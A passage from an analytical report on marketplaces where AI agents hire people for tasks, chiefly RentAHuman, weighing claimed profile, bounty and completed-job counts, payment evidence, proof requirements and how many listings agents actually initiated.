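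Sometimes the platform, rather than the agent, chooses the worker. On *Pay Humans*, an agent describes a job and sets a budget, and the platform matches the job to qualified experts. When the agent accepts the result, the expert is paid automatically. RentAPerson.ai is closer to RentAHuman. According to its *OpenClaw Agent Skill*, agents register through the API, post bounties and review applications themselves.

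Marketplaces also differ in how they check workers and their work. KlawWork verifies workers at three levels: an email address, a check that the worker is a live person, and full identification. Agents can set a minimum level when they search. WorkFunder focuses instead on the job and returns proof of completion stamped with a location. These descriptions come from the services themselves and don't show that many agents have used them.

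### From "AI needs your body" to "Hire humans for any task"

In March, RentAHuman's home page carried the slogans "AI needs your body" and "AI can't touch grass. You can." By 3 December, the page's title was "Hire humans for any task". RentAHuman still advertised itself to agents and offered to "give your AI a body", but the main button led to a web form for posting a bounty, and the link for connecting an agent was near the bottom of the page.

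The company had also begun to sell specific services to businesses. It had turned February's sign-holding stunt into an advertising product, and customers could plan a sign campaign using a map of foot traffic in San Francisco. They could also pay people to compare designs, test an app or supply data.

The launch text on Y Combinator's site still described a marketplace where agents "coordinate and pay people to do real world work", but most of its examples were things that companies want. RentAHuman said it was collecting data for AI and robotics firms, including recordings of household chores for training robots, and was helping to run an experimental laundromat managed by an AI. The laundromat could produce level 3 hires if the AI decides for itself that it needs someone to fix a machine or buy detergent.

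Agents cannot post some of the data jobs. The May guide describes "ongoing" data-collection bounties, which require a special permission named after "Figure", apparently the company that makes humanoid robots. RentAHuman deliberately left these bounties out of its MCP tools, but the partner sets them up through the API. Workers join them through the website after verifying a device. If the platform labels these bounties like other API postings, a count of programmatic jobs would include work that a robotics company ordered and no agent was allowed to request.

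## Counting the jobs and the workers

RentAHuman boasted of having handed out nearly 11,500 bounties to workers, according to We Got This Covered's *Terrifying new website lets AI rent humans to run its errands*, which relied on Newsweek. A bounty is only an offer of work, and the figure probably counted places for workers rather than bounties. Nearly all of those places were unfilled.

Publicity about these marketplaces mixes five quantities, which can differ widely for a single job. For example, a café might post a bounty for 100 people to follow its Instagram page, assign the job to 12 applicants, and accept screenshots from nine.

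| Quantity | What it counts | The café's bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Registered profiles | Accounts offering to work | Adds none |
| Listings | Public advertisements, or bounties | 1 |
| Worker spots | Places for workers on those listings | 100 |
| Filled spots | Places to which the requester has assigned a worker | 12 |
| Completed jobs | Work that a person did and the requester accepted | 9 |

The number of spots is the easiest count to inflate, because it depends only on what the requester enters. Twenty-four bounties with the maximum of 500 spots each could add 12,000 spots without anyone doing any work.

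### From 10,000 profiles to 787,000

On 2 February 2026, the day after the site opened, Liteplo announced in a post that ForkLog reproduced that more than 130 people had signed up. The count reportedly reached 10,000 within two days. The table shows the numbers RentAHuman displayed after that. Several figures come from press reports by ADN Radio (*¿Tu jefe es un Bot?*, 2026), Teletica (*Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos*, 2026) and Gizmodo's Spanish edition (Parolari, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, 2026).

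| Date in 2026 | Profiles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 174,000 | ADN Radio |
| 11 February | 392,000 | Teletica |
| By 20 February | 539,000 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| July | 776,000 | JURIST |
| September | over 800,000 | Clubic |
| 10 October | over 750,000 | Parolari |
| 3 December | over 787,000 | RentAHuman |

The count had passed two-thirds of its December level by 20 February, during the first wave of press coverage. It rose by only about 11,000 between July and December. It was higher in September than in December, possibly because RentAHuman removed accounts or people closed them. The October figure is a lower bound, so it does not show that the count fell by 50,000.

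Creating a profile does not commit anyone to working. The lawyer who wrote for JURIST signed up mostly out of curiosity. The reporter in TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA* registered, got 29 profile views and found no work. BitDegree reported that when the site had about 26,000 accounts, Liteplo acknowledged that some could be duplicates or impersonations. ForkLog describes an early security flaw that let people impersonate other users.

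Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers found only 83 visible profiles when the platform claimed more than 70,000. This is weak evidence that the other accounts were fake, because a directory may not show visitors every profile.

There were also very few agents. The News International reported early figures of around 80 active agents and 81,000 workers, or about 1,000 workers per agent. Landes gives almost the same ratio, with 70 agents and more than 70,000 people. There may have been fewer than 80 customers with agents, since one operator can connect several agents and an agent can be connected without ever posting a job. By 20 February, the bounties posted through software had come from just 10 MCP accounts and 18 API keys.

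The share of users who had connected a crypto wallet gives a better idea of how many workers were ready to receive money early on, when a wallet was the only way to get paid. ADN Radio reported that 13% had connected one, which would be about 22,600 of the 174,000 profiles in the same report. The percentage may not come from the company, since TechStory attributes a similar finding to outside observers of platform data. It also doesn't apply to later months, when workers no longer needed a wallet.

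### The February count

Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, queried RentAHuman's public API on 20 February at 15:16 UTC. The API required no login and returned all bounties except hidden or deleted ones. Each of the 303 records gave the task's description, price and status, along with the number of views, applications, spots and filled spots.

The bounties date from 5 to 20 February, with none from 18 or 19 February. More than half (57%) were from the first five days, so the sample mostly covers a launch period. It leaves out bounties posted before 5 February, those hidden or deleted, and anything requesters and workers arranged in private messages. The API's documentation does not specify how long the platform keeps old records. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly call their data a convenience sample, not a census. But they also call the 303 bounties "active", although requesters had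 already cancelled 50 and closed another 37 as completed.

At the time, the home page displayed "12,049 total bounties", about 40 times the 303 records that the API returned. Mehta and Deshkumar added up the worker spots in those records and got exactly 12,049, which explained the difference.

They suggest that the home page counted every spot in the platform's history, but then the two numbers would match only if no bounty had ever disappeared from the public records. It seems more likely that the home page added up the spots on the bounties still in those records. Either way, one bounty with 500 spots raised the "total bounties" by 500.

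Earlier totals probably had the same problem. ADN Radio reported 11,015 bounties on 7 February, when the site was less than a week old, and TV BUS reported about 11,500 later in the month. But the TV BUS reporter found only eight listings from the previous 24 hours and just over 100 from the previous week. This is consistent with the API data, which show requesters posting about 10 to 15 bounties a day from 10 February onward. At that rate, they would have needed more than two years to post 11,500.

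### How many spots had a worker

The best available figure for filled spots is 295. Divided by 12,049, it gives a fill rate of 2.4%.

Mehta and Deshkumar misdescribe this number when they write that 295 of the 303 bounties (97.4%) had all or some of their places filled. That would make RentAHuman look like a very busy market, but it contradicts their own status table.

| Status on 20 February | Bounties |
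|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partially filled | 9 |

Even if every assigned, completed and partially filled bounty had a worker, the total would be only 85 bounties, or 28%. The share was probably lower, because 35 of the 37 completed bounties had no filled spots. Mehta and Deshkumar also attribute 194 of the 295 to nine partially filled bounties, so 295 must be a number of spots.

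Their table of posting channels gives an overall fill rate of 0.8%, or about 96 filled spots. No channel in the table has a rate above 1.1%, so the channels can't combine to give 2.4%, and one of the two overall figures must be wrong. With either figure, more than 97% of the spots were empty. The partial breakdown of the 295 filled spots is a reason to prefer 2.4%, since the 0.8% has no breakdown. Settling the matter would take the individual records, which Mehta and Deshkumar plan to release only under controlled access.

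A fill rate can make a market look emptier than it is, because a requester can advertise 500 spots while needing 20 people. Counting bounties instead of spots avoids this. The 39 assigned bounties, nine partially filled ones and two completed ones with a filled spot total 50, so about one bounty in six seems to have found at least one worker.

Spots went unfilled even though there was no shortage of applicants. The median bounty had 29 applications, and one had 7,815. The total is 50,953 in the paper's text but 29,953 in its channel table, where the three channels add up to the lower number. Even the lower total is about 100 applications for each of the 295 filled spots. Landes mentions a $40 parcel pickup that drew 30 applicants and still wasn't completed.

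### The May count and the rival sites

YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, took a larger sample on 31 May to study what evidence listings require from workers. Searches of public pages yielded 981 listings after records with duplicate platform identifiers were removed. All but one came from RentAHuman. Two coders independently read every listing, and a third person settled their disagreements.

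YeckehZaare removed 202 of the 981 records because they did not offer anyone a job, which left 779. Those removed were promotional posts, posts by people advertising their own services and records that asked for no human action. The TV BUS reporter found similar posts in February, including some from hairdressers looking for clients and one in which the poster, apparently the AI model Claude, called it a development test and told people not to apply. Mehta and Deshkumar did not screen their 303 records this way. If a similar share were not real tasks, about 240 genuine offers would remain.

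The May sample isn't complete either. Some searches failed, so YeckehZaare combined separate searches by status and category. Every search in the "recruiting" category failed, so some recruiting listings may be missing. No one recorded why each listing was included, so it is impossible to confirm that all of them met the plan's criteria at the time. The 779 listings include 42 that a stricter rule would have removed as duplicates because their text was nearly the same as another listing's.

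Of the 981 listings, 531 (54%) were already marked "cancelled", compared with 17% in February. A cancellation does not show that a worker failed or went unpaid, and YeckehZaare treats these listings only as requests that someone had advertised. A requester might have hired someone elsewhere, lost interest or posted the job as a joke. Some increase is also natural as a site ages, if cancelled listings stay visible. Still, with so many listings cancelled, a site could show a large number of them and have very little work available.

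RentAHuman had 303 public bounties on 20 February and at least 980 on 31 May, so it added roughly seven a day over those 100 days, about half the rate in mid-February. Deleted listings and failed searches would make the true rate higher, so these figures are weak evidence that posting slowed, but stronger evidence that it did not rise sharply along with registrations.

The other marketplaces had almost no jobs listed. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. At a second check in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four postings. Agents can easily register and hire on these sites, so the lack of jobs suggests a lack of demand.

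Revenue suggests a similar picture for RentHuman.com, a separate marketplace with a similar name. TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com* (2026), which draws on the site's payment account, put the marketplace's all-time revenue at $92 in late November, nine months after its founding. Revenue is an imperfect measure of jobs here because RentHuman.com pays workers in crypto, and some payments may never pass through that account. Still, a busy marketplace would probably have earned more.

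### The founders' claims about completed jobs

RentAHuman's founders first claimed about 1,000 completed jobs and later more than 5,500. These are the only totals for completed jobs, the number that matters most to workers, and neither public sample is enough to confirm them.

The February bounties had at most 295 filled spots, well short of 1,000. Only two had both the status "completed" and a worker on record. The founders' total could still be accurate if it includes later bounties, or private hires that the public API does not return. Photo and video bounties that need no application can also be done without leaving a filled spot.

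The May sample shows much less activity than 5,500 jobs would require. It had 450 listings that weren't cancelled, including open ones on which work may not have started. Even if all 450 had led to completed work, each listing would have needed an average of 12 workers to produce 5,500 jobs. A few large bounties could account for much of that total. The data-collection business could also raise it quickly if RentAHuman counts each recording of a household chore as a job, but 5,500 jobs would then mean something different from 5,500 errands.

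To verify the claim, RentAHuman would first have to define a completed job. It could then give an independent auditor a dated list of jobs that has a separate entry for each worker and includes the requester's acceptance and a payment reference. The auditor could match a random sample against Stripe or blockchain records and ask some of the workers what they did. Test postings and jobs from people connected with the company would have to be counted separately. This matters because Liteplo worked at one of the "real companies" he cited as early users, as Teletica noted from Gizmodo's reporting.

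The platform's fee income would be a simpler check. Clubic found in September that RentAHuman charged clients an 18% commission on top of escrow payments. The median price in February was $25 per worker. If the average completed job had paid that much and carried the same fee, 5,500 jobs would have earned workers $137,500 and the company about $25,000 in commission. Much lower fee income would suggest that many of the jobs paid very little or nothing, or were handled outside escrow.

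YeckehZaare's figures from May appear to be the latest systematic count of listings, and both Pérez Colomé and Parolari relied on them in October. Parolari cautioned that hundreds of thousands of profiles did not mean there was an equivalent amount of work. On 3 December, RentAHuman's home page showed the number of profiles but no total for bounties, filled spots or completed jobs.

### How much of the work was physical

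RentAHuman's original selling point was that AI agents need humans to do physical work, but the two studies' findings seem to differ on how often its jobs required any. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 91.7% of bounties in February allowed remote work. In May, YeckehZaare's coders found that 378 of the 779 real tasks (48.5%) involved physical action.

The results differ mostly because the studies measured different things. The February figure uses a listing field that marks whether a worker can do the job remotely. The coders in May read the whole listing and judged whether the job required someone to act in the physical world. A job can be marked as remote and still require physical action.

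| Job | Open to workers anywhere? | Physical action? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an Instagram page | Yes | No |
| Hold a sign in a busy place in your own city | Yes | Yes |
| Walk in circles in front of Porto City Hall | No | Yes |

TV BUS quoted the advertisement for the sign job, which a requester could reasonably mark as remote because any city would do. The Porto job, which Pérez Colomé describes, paid €9 for ten minutes of slow walking and a video, and only a person in Porto could do it. If both percentages applied to the same set of listings, at least 40% would, like the sign job, involve physical work that a person could do almost anywhere.

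The percentages do not apply to the same listings, because the samples were taken three months apart and only YeckehZaare removed posts that offered no real task. In the February sample, Mehta and Deshkumar describe the remaining 8.3% as 14 on-site bounties, but 8.3% of 303 is 25. Fourteen is 8.3% of the 168 bounties that were still open, so they may have calculated the percentage from only those.

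The May figure is the better measure of physical work. The coders' agreement on physical action scored 0.96, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human reviewers also corrected the results of an automated keyword search, which had flagged 425 of the 779 listings. They removed 114 of those and added 67 that the search had missed.

But 48.5% probably overestimates the share of jobs in which the task itself was physical. The coders did not separate the task from the proof that it was done, so a listing could count as physical because the worker had to go somewhere to photograph the result of online work. Physical action can also happen at home, so iProfesional is wrong to describe the 48.5% as in-person errands. According to Pérez Colomé, the most common categories in May included marketing campaigns, creative tasks, field research and hiring, and many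 such jobs would fit on an ordinary freelance site.

Both percentages count a listing once, whether it has one spot or 500. This probably overstates the physical share of the work people got, because an online campaign can take on far more workers than a delivery can. In February, two-thirds of the filled spots were on nine bounties, most of them for social-media tasks such as following an account.

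## Who was paid, and what they had to prove

A worker who is selected for a job may never be paid. RentAHuman's home page does not show the total paid to workers, so the evidence about pay comes mostly from individual jobs. Press reports describe only a handful of these in any detail, and some accounts are much more convincing than others.

### Five kinds of payment evidence

A platform's own total, such as the founders' figure of more than 5,500 completed jobs, is the weakest evidence. It doesn't identify individual jobs, so a reporter can't find the people involved and ask them what happened.

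A "completed" status is slightly better evidence because it belongs to one listing with a date and a price, but it shows only that a requester marked the job as completed. Even when someone has done the work, payment can arrive after the status changes. *Escrow release is now fully automatic*, a notice from the marketplace dealwork.ai, described a fault that could delay workers' payment after buyers had approved the work. The company said completed contracts would now move to payment within 15 minutes.

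A worker's own post or screenshot is stronger evidence still, since at least one person says they received money. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, an early article about RentAHuman, includes a 5 February 2026 post by the X user Form_young, who wrote "I got paid" and attached an image. The article doesn't say what the job was or how much it paid. Screenshots are also easy to edit, and a worker may be a friend of the requester.

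A named worker who confirms the payment to a reporter is a stronger source, because the reporter can ask for the messages and the bank record, and the worker has a reputation to lose.

The strongest evidence that someone was paid for a job is a transaction between the two parties' accounts that matches the job in amount and timing.

### The documented payments

The table lists four marketplace jobs with some public evidence about payment. The lobster job comes from Wilkins's article *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* on the technology site Futurism.

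| Job in 2026 | Worker | Sum | Evidence about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated, by 5 February | X user Form_young | Not stated | The worker's post, with an image (Qazinform) |
| Releasing a lobster near Puerto Vallarta, March | Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez | $270 | The agent and its operators say they paid; the worker says he got nothing (Wilkins) |
| Holding a sign in Budapest, October | Unnamed | $70 | The requester's account, with a photograph (Pérez Colomé) |
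| Walking in circles in Porto, by October | Unnamed | €9 | A report that someone did the job (Pérez Colomé) |

None of the four jobs has a published transaction record or a named worker who confirmed receiving the money. Some other jobs may be better documented. WIRED covered the man in Toronto who held a sign for an agent, though Daily Friend's version of his story is second-hand. Semafor reported that the agent at the convention paid for its beer delivery.

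The Budapest job is the most convincing of the four. Peter Weiler, the artist who posted it, told Pérez Colomé that he was trying out the platform, and he had no obvious reason to invent a $70 expense. The photograph shows that someone held the sign, but Weiler supplied it himself, and there is no account from the worker. The job took two hours, so the rate was $35 an hour before any travel.

The Porto job paid €9 for ten minutes of walking, which is €54 an hour. The real rate was probably lower, because the worker also had to get to City Hall, record a video and send it in. If the whole job took an hour, the worker earned €9 an hour.

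The lobster job shows how hard it can be to confirm a payment, even when everyone involved is posting about it. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman, whose operators said they had trained it on the work of comedians, hired Alvarez, a content creator, to return a wild-caught lobster to the sea. Alvarez rented a dinghy and posted photographs and underwater footage. Klawfman announced that the $270 had left escrow, but Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days without getting paid. The agent's anonymous operators told Wilkins they had sent the money but something might have gone wrong on RentAHuman. Alvarez did not respond to Wilkins's request for comment.

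All of these statements could be true. Releasing escrow may only move money into a worker's balance on the platform, where a technical fault or an unfinished payout setup could hold it. Or the money could have arrived after Alvarez complained. The $270 payment can be neither confirmed nor ruled out without RentAHuman's payment records, which are not public.

### Two days without earnings, and a test job

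The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on RentAHuman in February and made nothing in two days. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, then $5. No agent contacted him at either rate. He also applied for a $10 bounty for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but never heard back.

An agent called Adi accepted Rogers almost immediately for a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic. The job turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI start-up, and Rogers ignored the follow-up message. The agent then sent him ten messages within 24 hours, some only half an hour apart, and began emailing his work address.

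His last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he took a taxi to the pickup point and his contact changed the meeting place during the ride. When he arrived, the flyers weren't ready, and he was supposed to come back that afternoon. If the taxi cost $20, he would have needed to put up 40 flyers to recover the fare.

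Rogers's experience is better evidence of a shortage of worthwhile jobs than of cheating. He dropped the $110 job himself, and neither account mentions him putting up any flyers or finishing the podcast task. Neither article quotes a response from RentAHuman.

A clearer example of work without pay is the February researchers' test, in which one of them followed an Instagram page and got nothing for it. Mehta and Deshkumar call this pattern "engage-then-ghost". The requester gets what they wanted while the worker is still an applicant and not yet owed payment. Escrow does not help, because it protects only workers the requester has hired.

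### Ghosting or a lack of buyers

Mehta and Deshkumar think the practice is widespread, mainly because 35 bounties were marked "completed" with no filled spots. They read this as a sign that requesters were systematically taking applicants' work and then closing the listing.

The status data can't support that conclusion, because a completed bounty with no filled spots has several possible explanations. The requester may have collected 200 free follows, closed a test post, found a worker elsewhere, or lost interest and clicked "completed" instead of "cancelled". The study has no evidence from other applicants about whether they had done any work before the listing closed. Even if all 35 requesters had cheated, their listings would make up only 12% of the 303 bounties.

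The other explanation is that RentAHuman was a new market with very few buyers. On 20 February it claimed to have nearly 1,800 workers for each public bounty. At that ratio, most applicants would have earned nothing even if every requester had been honest.

But a lack of buyers does not fully explain the figures either. There were only about two and a half applications for each advertised spot, so requesters could in principle have taken on a large share of the applicants, yet they left nearly all the spots empty. Some probably entered a large number of spots without much thought, or were just experimenting with the site. Others may have got what they wanted without assigning anyone.

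How much a worker could lose depended on the job. Someone who applies to deliver a parcel normally waits for an answer before setting out, so if the requester disappears, they lose only the time they spent applying. Following an account takes a few seconds, and an applicant may well do it before being accepted, to stand out. Few people would pursue a requester for $1, but a requester with 500 such applicants could avoid paying $500. Workers face the same risk with photo and video bounties that let them upload files without applying, and they do more work for each submission.

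Most of the unsuccessful applications probably failed because there were too few serious buyers. In a smaller number of cases, requesters probably ghosted people who had already done the work. To get better evidence, researchers could ask a random sample of applicants whether they had sent proof before the requester accepted them, or compare the number of new followers on a promoted page with the number of workers the requester paid.

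Fairwork, an Oxford project that sets standards for working conditions on digital platforms, would hold RentAHuman responsible for both problems. Under its standard for online work, clients must not have the option of not paying. Fairwork also counts time spent applying for jobs as working time and asks platforms to prevent a large oversupply of workers.

### What an application was worth

In February, 29,953 applications filled 295 spots, a success rate of about 1%. At the median price of $25, an application was therefore worth roughly 25 cents on average, before travel and other costs. Someone who sent 12 applications in an hour would have made about $3 on average for that hour, and would still have needed time to do any job they got. Hardly anyone would have earned that average, since nearly all applications brought nothing.

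The paper's other total, 50,953 applications, would reduce the estimate to 14 cents. The smaller total is probably correct, because Mehta and Deshkumar also report that 5.3% of 568,948 views led to an application, which is about 30,000 applications.

The estimate of 25 cents per application is probably too high, because many of the filled spots were on social-media campaigns, which paid less than the typical listing. The five bounties that the paper classifies as social-media manipulation had a median price of $1. If the 194 filled spots on the nine partially filled bounties paid $1 each and the other 101 paid $25 each, the total would be $2,719, or 9 cents per application. Workers may have received less than that, because a filled spot does not show that the worker was paid.

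The estimate could be too low for three reasons. About one bounty in seven was priced by the hour, so a long job could pay several times the listed amount. Requesters may have hired people for the 168 open bounties after 20 February. The figures also leave out private hires. These omissions would have to be very large to make applying worthwhile for most people.

RentAHuman may have earned more from its users than workers earned from public bounties. At $25 each, the 295 filled spots come to $7,375, well below the $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue that Liteplo claimed on Y Combinator's site. The comparison is loose because the revenue figure is the founder's own and some of the money probably came from requesters who needed an API key.

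### Proving a job to someone who wasn't there

In December, RentAHuman summed up the process on its home page as "Prompt. Proof. Payment." The requester decides at the start what proof the worker must send.

Checking the work is fairly straightforward when the proof is also the product. In early February, according to The Decoder, an AI collective offered $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". A requester can judge such a photo by looking at it. A delivery or a street performance is much harder to check, because the submitted file is only indirect evidence that it took place.

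**Photographs.** A photograph can show that a parcel is on a doorstep, but not that it stayed there. A worker can send an old picture, take one from the internet, or have an image generator make one. Requesters sometimes ask for the file's metadata, the hidden fields that record the time, the camera and often the coordinates. In the February data, an account with the display name "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with GPS tags and the metadata intact. But ordinary software can rewrite those fields, so checking them is more likely to catch careless workers than dishonest ones. A good precaution is to send the worker a random word after hiring them and ask them to write it on a piece of paper and include it in the picture. This rules out old photographs, though not edited ones.

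**Video.** A continuous recording takes more effort to fake and shows how long something lasted, but it can still miss the important part. Klawfman's operators said that Alvarez's video did not show the moment the lobster was released. Someone hired to hold a sign for two hours could film the first five minutes and go home, and a requester who demands two hours of video has to find time to check it.

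A phone's location data shows where the phone was, unless someone has faked it, and apps for faking it are easy to get. Even genuine data doesn't show what the worker did there, or whether someone else was carrying the phone.

A receipt shows that someone bought an item, but the worker may have returned it afterward. Phone calls are even harder to check. A system called GroundAssist posted bounties asking people to call a public library, confirm its opening hours, and report the number they had dialed and the time of the call. A worker could have copied the hours from the library's website and made up the rest.

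Mehta and Deshkumar also found that some of GroundAssist's return addresses used a code that means "this computer" on whatever machine opens it. They treat this as a sign of automation. It also means that a worker who clicked the link would have sent the report to their own computer instead of to the requester.

The recipient is often the best witness to a delivery. An account called Clawdia wanted someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. The man could easily have confirmed whether the drink arrived. But a recipient may not answer, or may deny receiving the item to help the requester avoid paying, and many jobs have no recipient.

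Whoever reviews the proof can also make mistakes. Klawfman could not view photographs or video, so its operators described them to it. "We tell him the facts," they told Wilkins. The agent scolded Alvarez for the missing footage, but its judgment depended entirely on what the operators had seen and chosen to pass on. An agent that can process images doesn't need these descriptions, but it could still accept a convincing fake or reject a genuine photograph taken in bad light. If the worker's payment is disputed, RentAHuman's staff also have to decide without having seen the task done.

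### What requesters asked for

The best data on proof requirements come from YeckehZaare's study of 779 listings in May. The coders recorded which of 11 kinds of evidence each listing required, and whether it required physical action or recurring monitoring.

| Requirement | Share of listings | What the coders counted |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.8% | Written confirmation or a description of the work |
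| Physical action | 48.5% | Acting in the physical world, whether or not as proof |
| Photo | 37.1% | A photograph |
| Identity | 30.9% | Anything that identifies the individual worker |
| Link | 29.7% | A link to the work or to evidence of it |
| Video | 26.6% | A recording |
| Account | 24.4% | Signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account |
| Screenshot | 20.3% | An image of a screen |
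| Recurring monitoring | 19.4% | Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions |
| Public post | 15.8% | Something the worker publishes for others to see |
| Location | 10.7% | Evidence of where the worker was |
| Financial | 10.3% | A purchase, a receipt or an account balance |
| Phone | 5.5% | A call or a text message |

Requesters asked workers for evidence of identity almost three times as often as evidence of location, which is surprising for a site that sells physical presence. At least 78% of the listings that involved physical action did not ask for evidence of location, although a photo or video may have shown the place anyway. The identity category, at 30.9% of listings, is broader than requests for a passport or other official document.

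Workers cannot rely on a quick search to find these conditions. YeckehZaare's automated keyword rules flagged identity proof in 44 listings, while the people who read the full text found it in 241. The rules flagged demands for repeated checks in 33 listings, and the final human review found them in 151.

YeckehZaare combined the requirements into a Proof Burden Score. Coders gave each listing a base score from 0 to 4, according to its most demanding requirement. They added a point for each of three conditions, up to a total score of 5: more than one kind of evidence, physical action together with proof or monitoring, and public posting or use of a personal account.

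| Score | What gives a listing this base score | Share of listings with this final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No stated proof, or a brief acknowledgement | 13.1% |
| 1 | Private text about the work, or a private link to it | 11.3% |
| 2 | A screenshot, photo or other evidence of the product | 12.5% |
| 3 | Video, public-post, account, location or financial proof | 6.9% |
| 4 | Identity proof, recurring monitoring, or physical action with certain other requirements | 8.5% |
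| 5 | None; a listing gets here only through added points | 47.8% |

YeckehZaare calls the 438 listings (56.2%) that scored 4 or 5 "severe", a label that refers to the score and doesn't mean the listings harmed anyone. The Porto walk would score 4, with a base of 3 for the video and a point for combining physical action with proof, or 5 if the coders counted the view of City Hall as location proof. Following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot could also score 5, with a base of 3 for using an account, a point for the second kind of evidence, and another for the account again. Most people would probably find ten minutes of filmed pacing in a public square more of an imposition than following a page.

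YeckehZaare acknowledges that the score can count account use twice, but found that removing the extra point would take only 15 listings out of the severe band. A bigger problem is how much the score leaves out, since the 438 listings had 154 different combinations of requirements. The largest group, 199 listings, asked for identity proof, and two others of about 100 each involved physical action with proof or recurring monitoring. YeckehZaare therefore recommends describing any single job by its list of requirements rather than its score.

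The coding was fairly reliable, with the two coders giving the same score to 81.8% of the 981 records. But one adjudicator made the final decision on most listings, and YeckehZaare chose the scoring rules without testing them on workers. The coding also didn't separate proof from the job itself, so a listing for a photographer could count as requiring photo proof just because the requester wanted photographs.

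The study covers what requesters asked for, not what workers handed over. YeckehZaare warns against using the score to set pay, moderate listings or advise workers before further testing.

In an exploratory comparison, 75.0% of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label asked for at least one of physical action, location proof or recurring monitoring, compared with 55.3% of the 676 labeled "human". The shares with a severe score were close, at 58.3% and 55.9%. YeckehZaare chose the three-part comparison after seeing the data, and the 72 listings came from only 20 display names. Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of the agent-or-bot group but 7.8% of the human group, and without it the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The gap may reflect the kind of work that a few busy accounts posted.

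## How much of the hiring agents began themselves

Operators rarely release their agents' logs, so outsiders have to judge RentAHuman's listings by the channel each one came through, the requester's label, and the listing's timing and wording. These can be good evidence that software was involved, but they are much weaker evidence of whose idea the job was.

### The posting channel

Of the 303 bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The two programmatic channels account for 32.7%. RentAHuman's server sets the prefix in the poster's identifier according to how the poster logged in, so posters can't choose it themselves. This makes the channel the most reliable of the public records.

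The 32.7% is a lower bound for postings sent by software. Every API or MCP posting needs a program to send it, but any posting an agent made through a web browser is counted among the 204 website bounties.

But the number of jobs agents decided on could be lower or higher than 99. All 99 could be at level 1 or 2 on the initiation scale, if people wrote the advertisements or told their agents what to post. The count could also miss jobs that agents decided on but people posted. For example, an agent planning a shop opening might conclude that it needs photographs of the street and ask its operator to get them. If the operator then fills in RentAHuman's web form, the hire is at level 3, but the listing looks like any other human posting.

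The 99 bounties came from 10 MCP accounts and 18 API keys, and the five busiest posted 49 of them. One MCP account, which used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20. Without that account, the programmatic share would drop to 27.9%. The 28 accounts and keys may represent fewer than 28 operators, because one account can hold up to ten active API keys under the May guide on Pkg Stats. GroundAssist, the system that asked people to phone a library, used two keys.

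After launch week the programmatic share fell from about 39% to 24.3%. From 5 to 9 February, roughly 21 bounties a day came through the website and 13 through software. For the rest of the period, leaving out the two days with no postings, the averages fell to about 11 through the website and 3 or 4 through software. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that automated early adopters became less prominent as ordinary website users joined, but the fall in website posting doesn't fit this very well. It seems more likely that people who were trying out their agents lost interest, and the loss of one or two busy accounts could explain much of the drop.

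### The requester label

In February, the label was useless for finding agents, because 300 of the 303 bounties were labeled "human", including those from accounts that called themselves "Claude" and "Cursor Agent". Two of the remaining three were labeled "other" and one "founder". Mehta and Deshkumar describe "human" as the default for API and MCP postings, so many requesters probably never chose it. They report that all 99 of those postings had this label, but that may be slightly wrong, because elsewhere they say that "OmegaAI Bot", the name of a busy API account, was labeled "other".

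The labels were more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare found 676 of 779 listings (86.8%) labeled "human", 72 (9.2%) labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 labeled "other". The sample command for posting a bounty in that month's guide includes a field for the agent's type, with "clawdbot" already filled in. Anyone running a script could leave that in place and give their listing an agent label, and an agent's software could presumably send "human" instead.

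The 72 agent-labeled listings appeared under only 20 display names, and one name accounts for half of them. To check the results, YeckehZaare excluded one name that had listings with both labels. This reduced the agent group from 72 to 36 and the human group from 676 to 663, so that name must have had 36 listings labeled as an agent's and 13 labeled as a person's. Several requesters may have shared the name, but if there was only one, the same requester's listings had different labels.

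The two studies don't show whether agents' share of the listings rose or fell between February and May, because their figures measure different things. In February, 32.7% of the 303 bounties came through certain channels, but none had a label naming an agent. The May figure of 9.2% counts only listings with certain labels. Going by labels alone, the share rose from zero to 9.2%, but that whole increase could come from a change in how RentAHuman or its users filled in the label field.

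The samples also differ. Only YeckehZaare screened out posts that offered no real task, and some of the remaining listings may date from February. To measure a trend, researchers would need the same field from both dates, but YeckehZaare counted labels rather than channels.

### Bursts, templates and return addresses

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for signs of automation in the posts themselves, starting with their speed.

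| February bounties | API or MCP | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Posted within a minute of the previous one | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| Posted within five minutes of the previous one | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Median gap | 4 minutes | 34 minutes |

These are gaps between consecutive posts in the same type of channel, even if different accounts made them, so two strangers who happen to post at the same time look like a burst. The gaps between posts from a single account are better evidence. The account that sometimes called itself "Claude" posted its 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, and an API account called "ForgoneAI" posted nine with a median gap of 43 seconds. Hardly anyone could write that many different advertisements by hand at that speed.

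But a person could write the advertisements in advance and run a script that posts them. A person could also give an agent a list of 20 errands to advertise, and the agent might well take half a minute to write and post each one. A language model would then have written every listing, but the jobs would still be at level 2.

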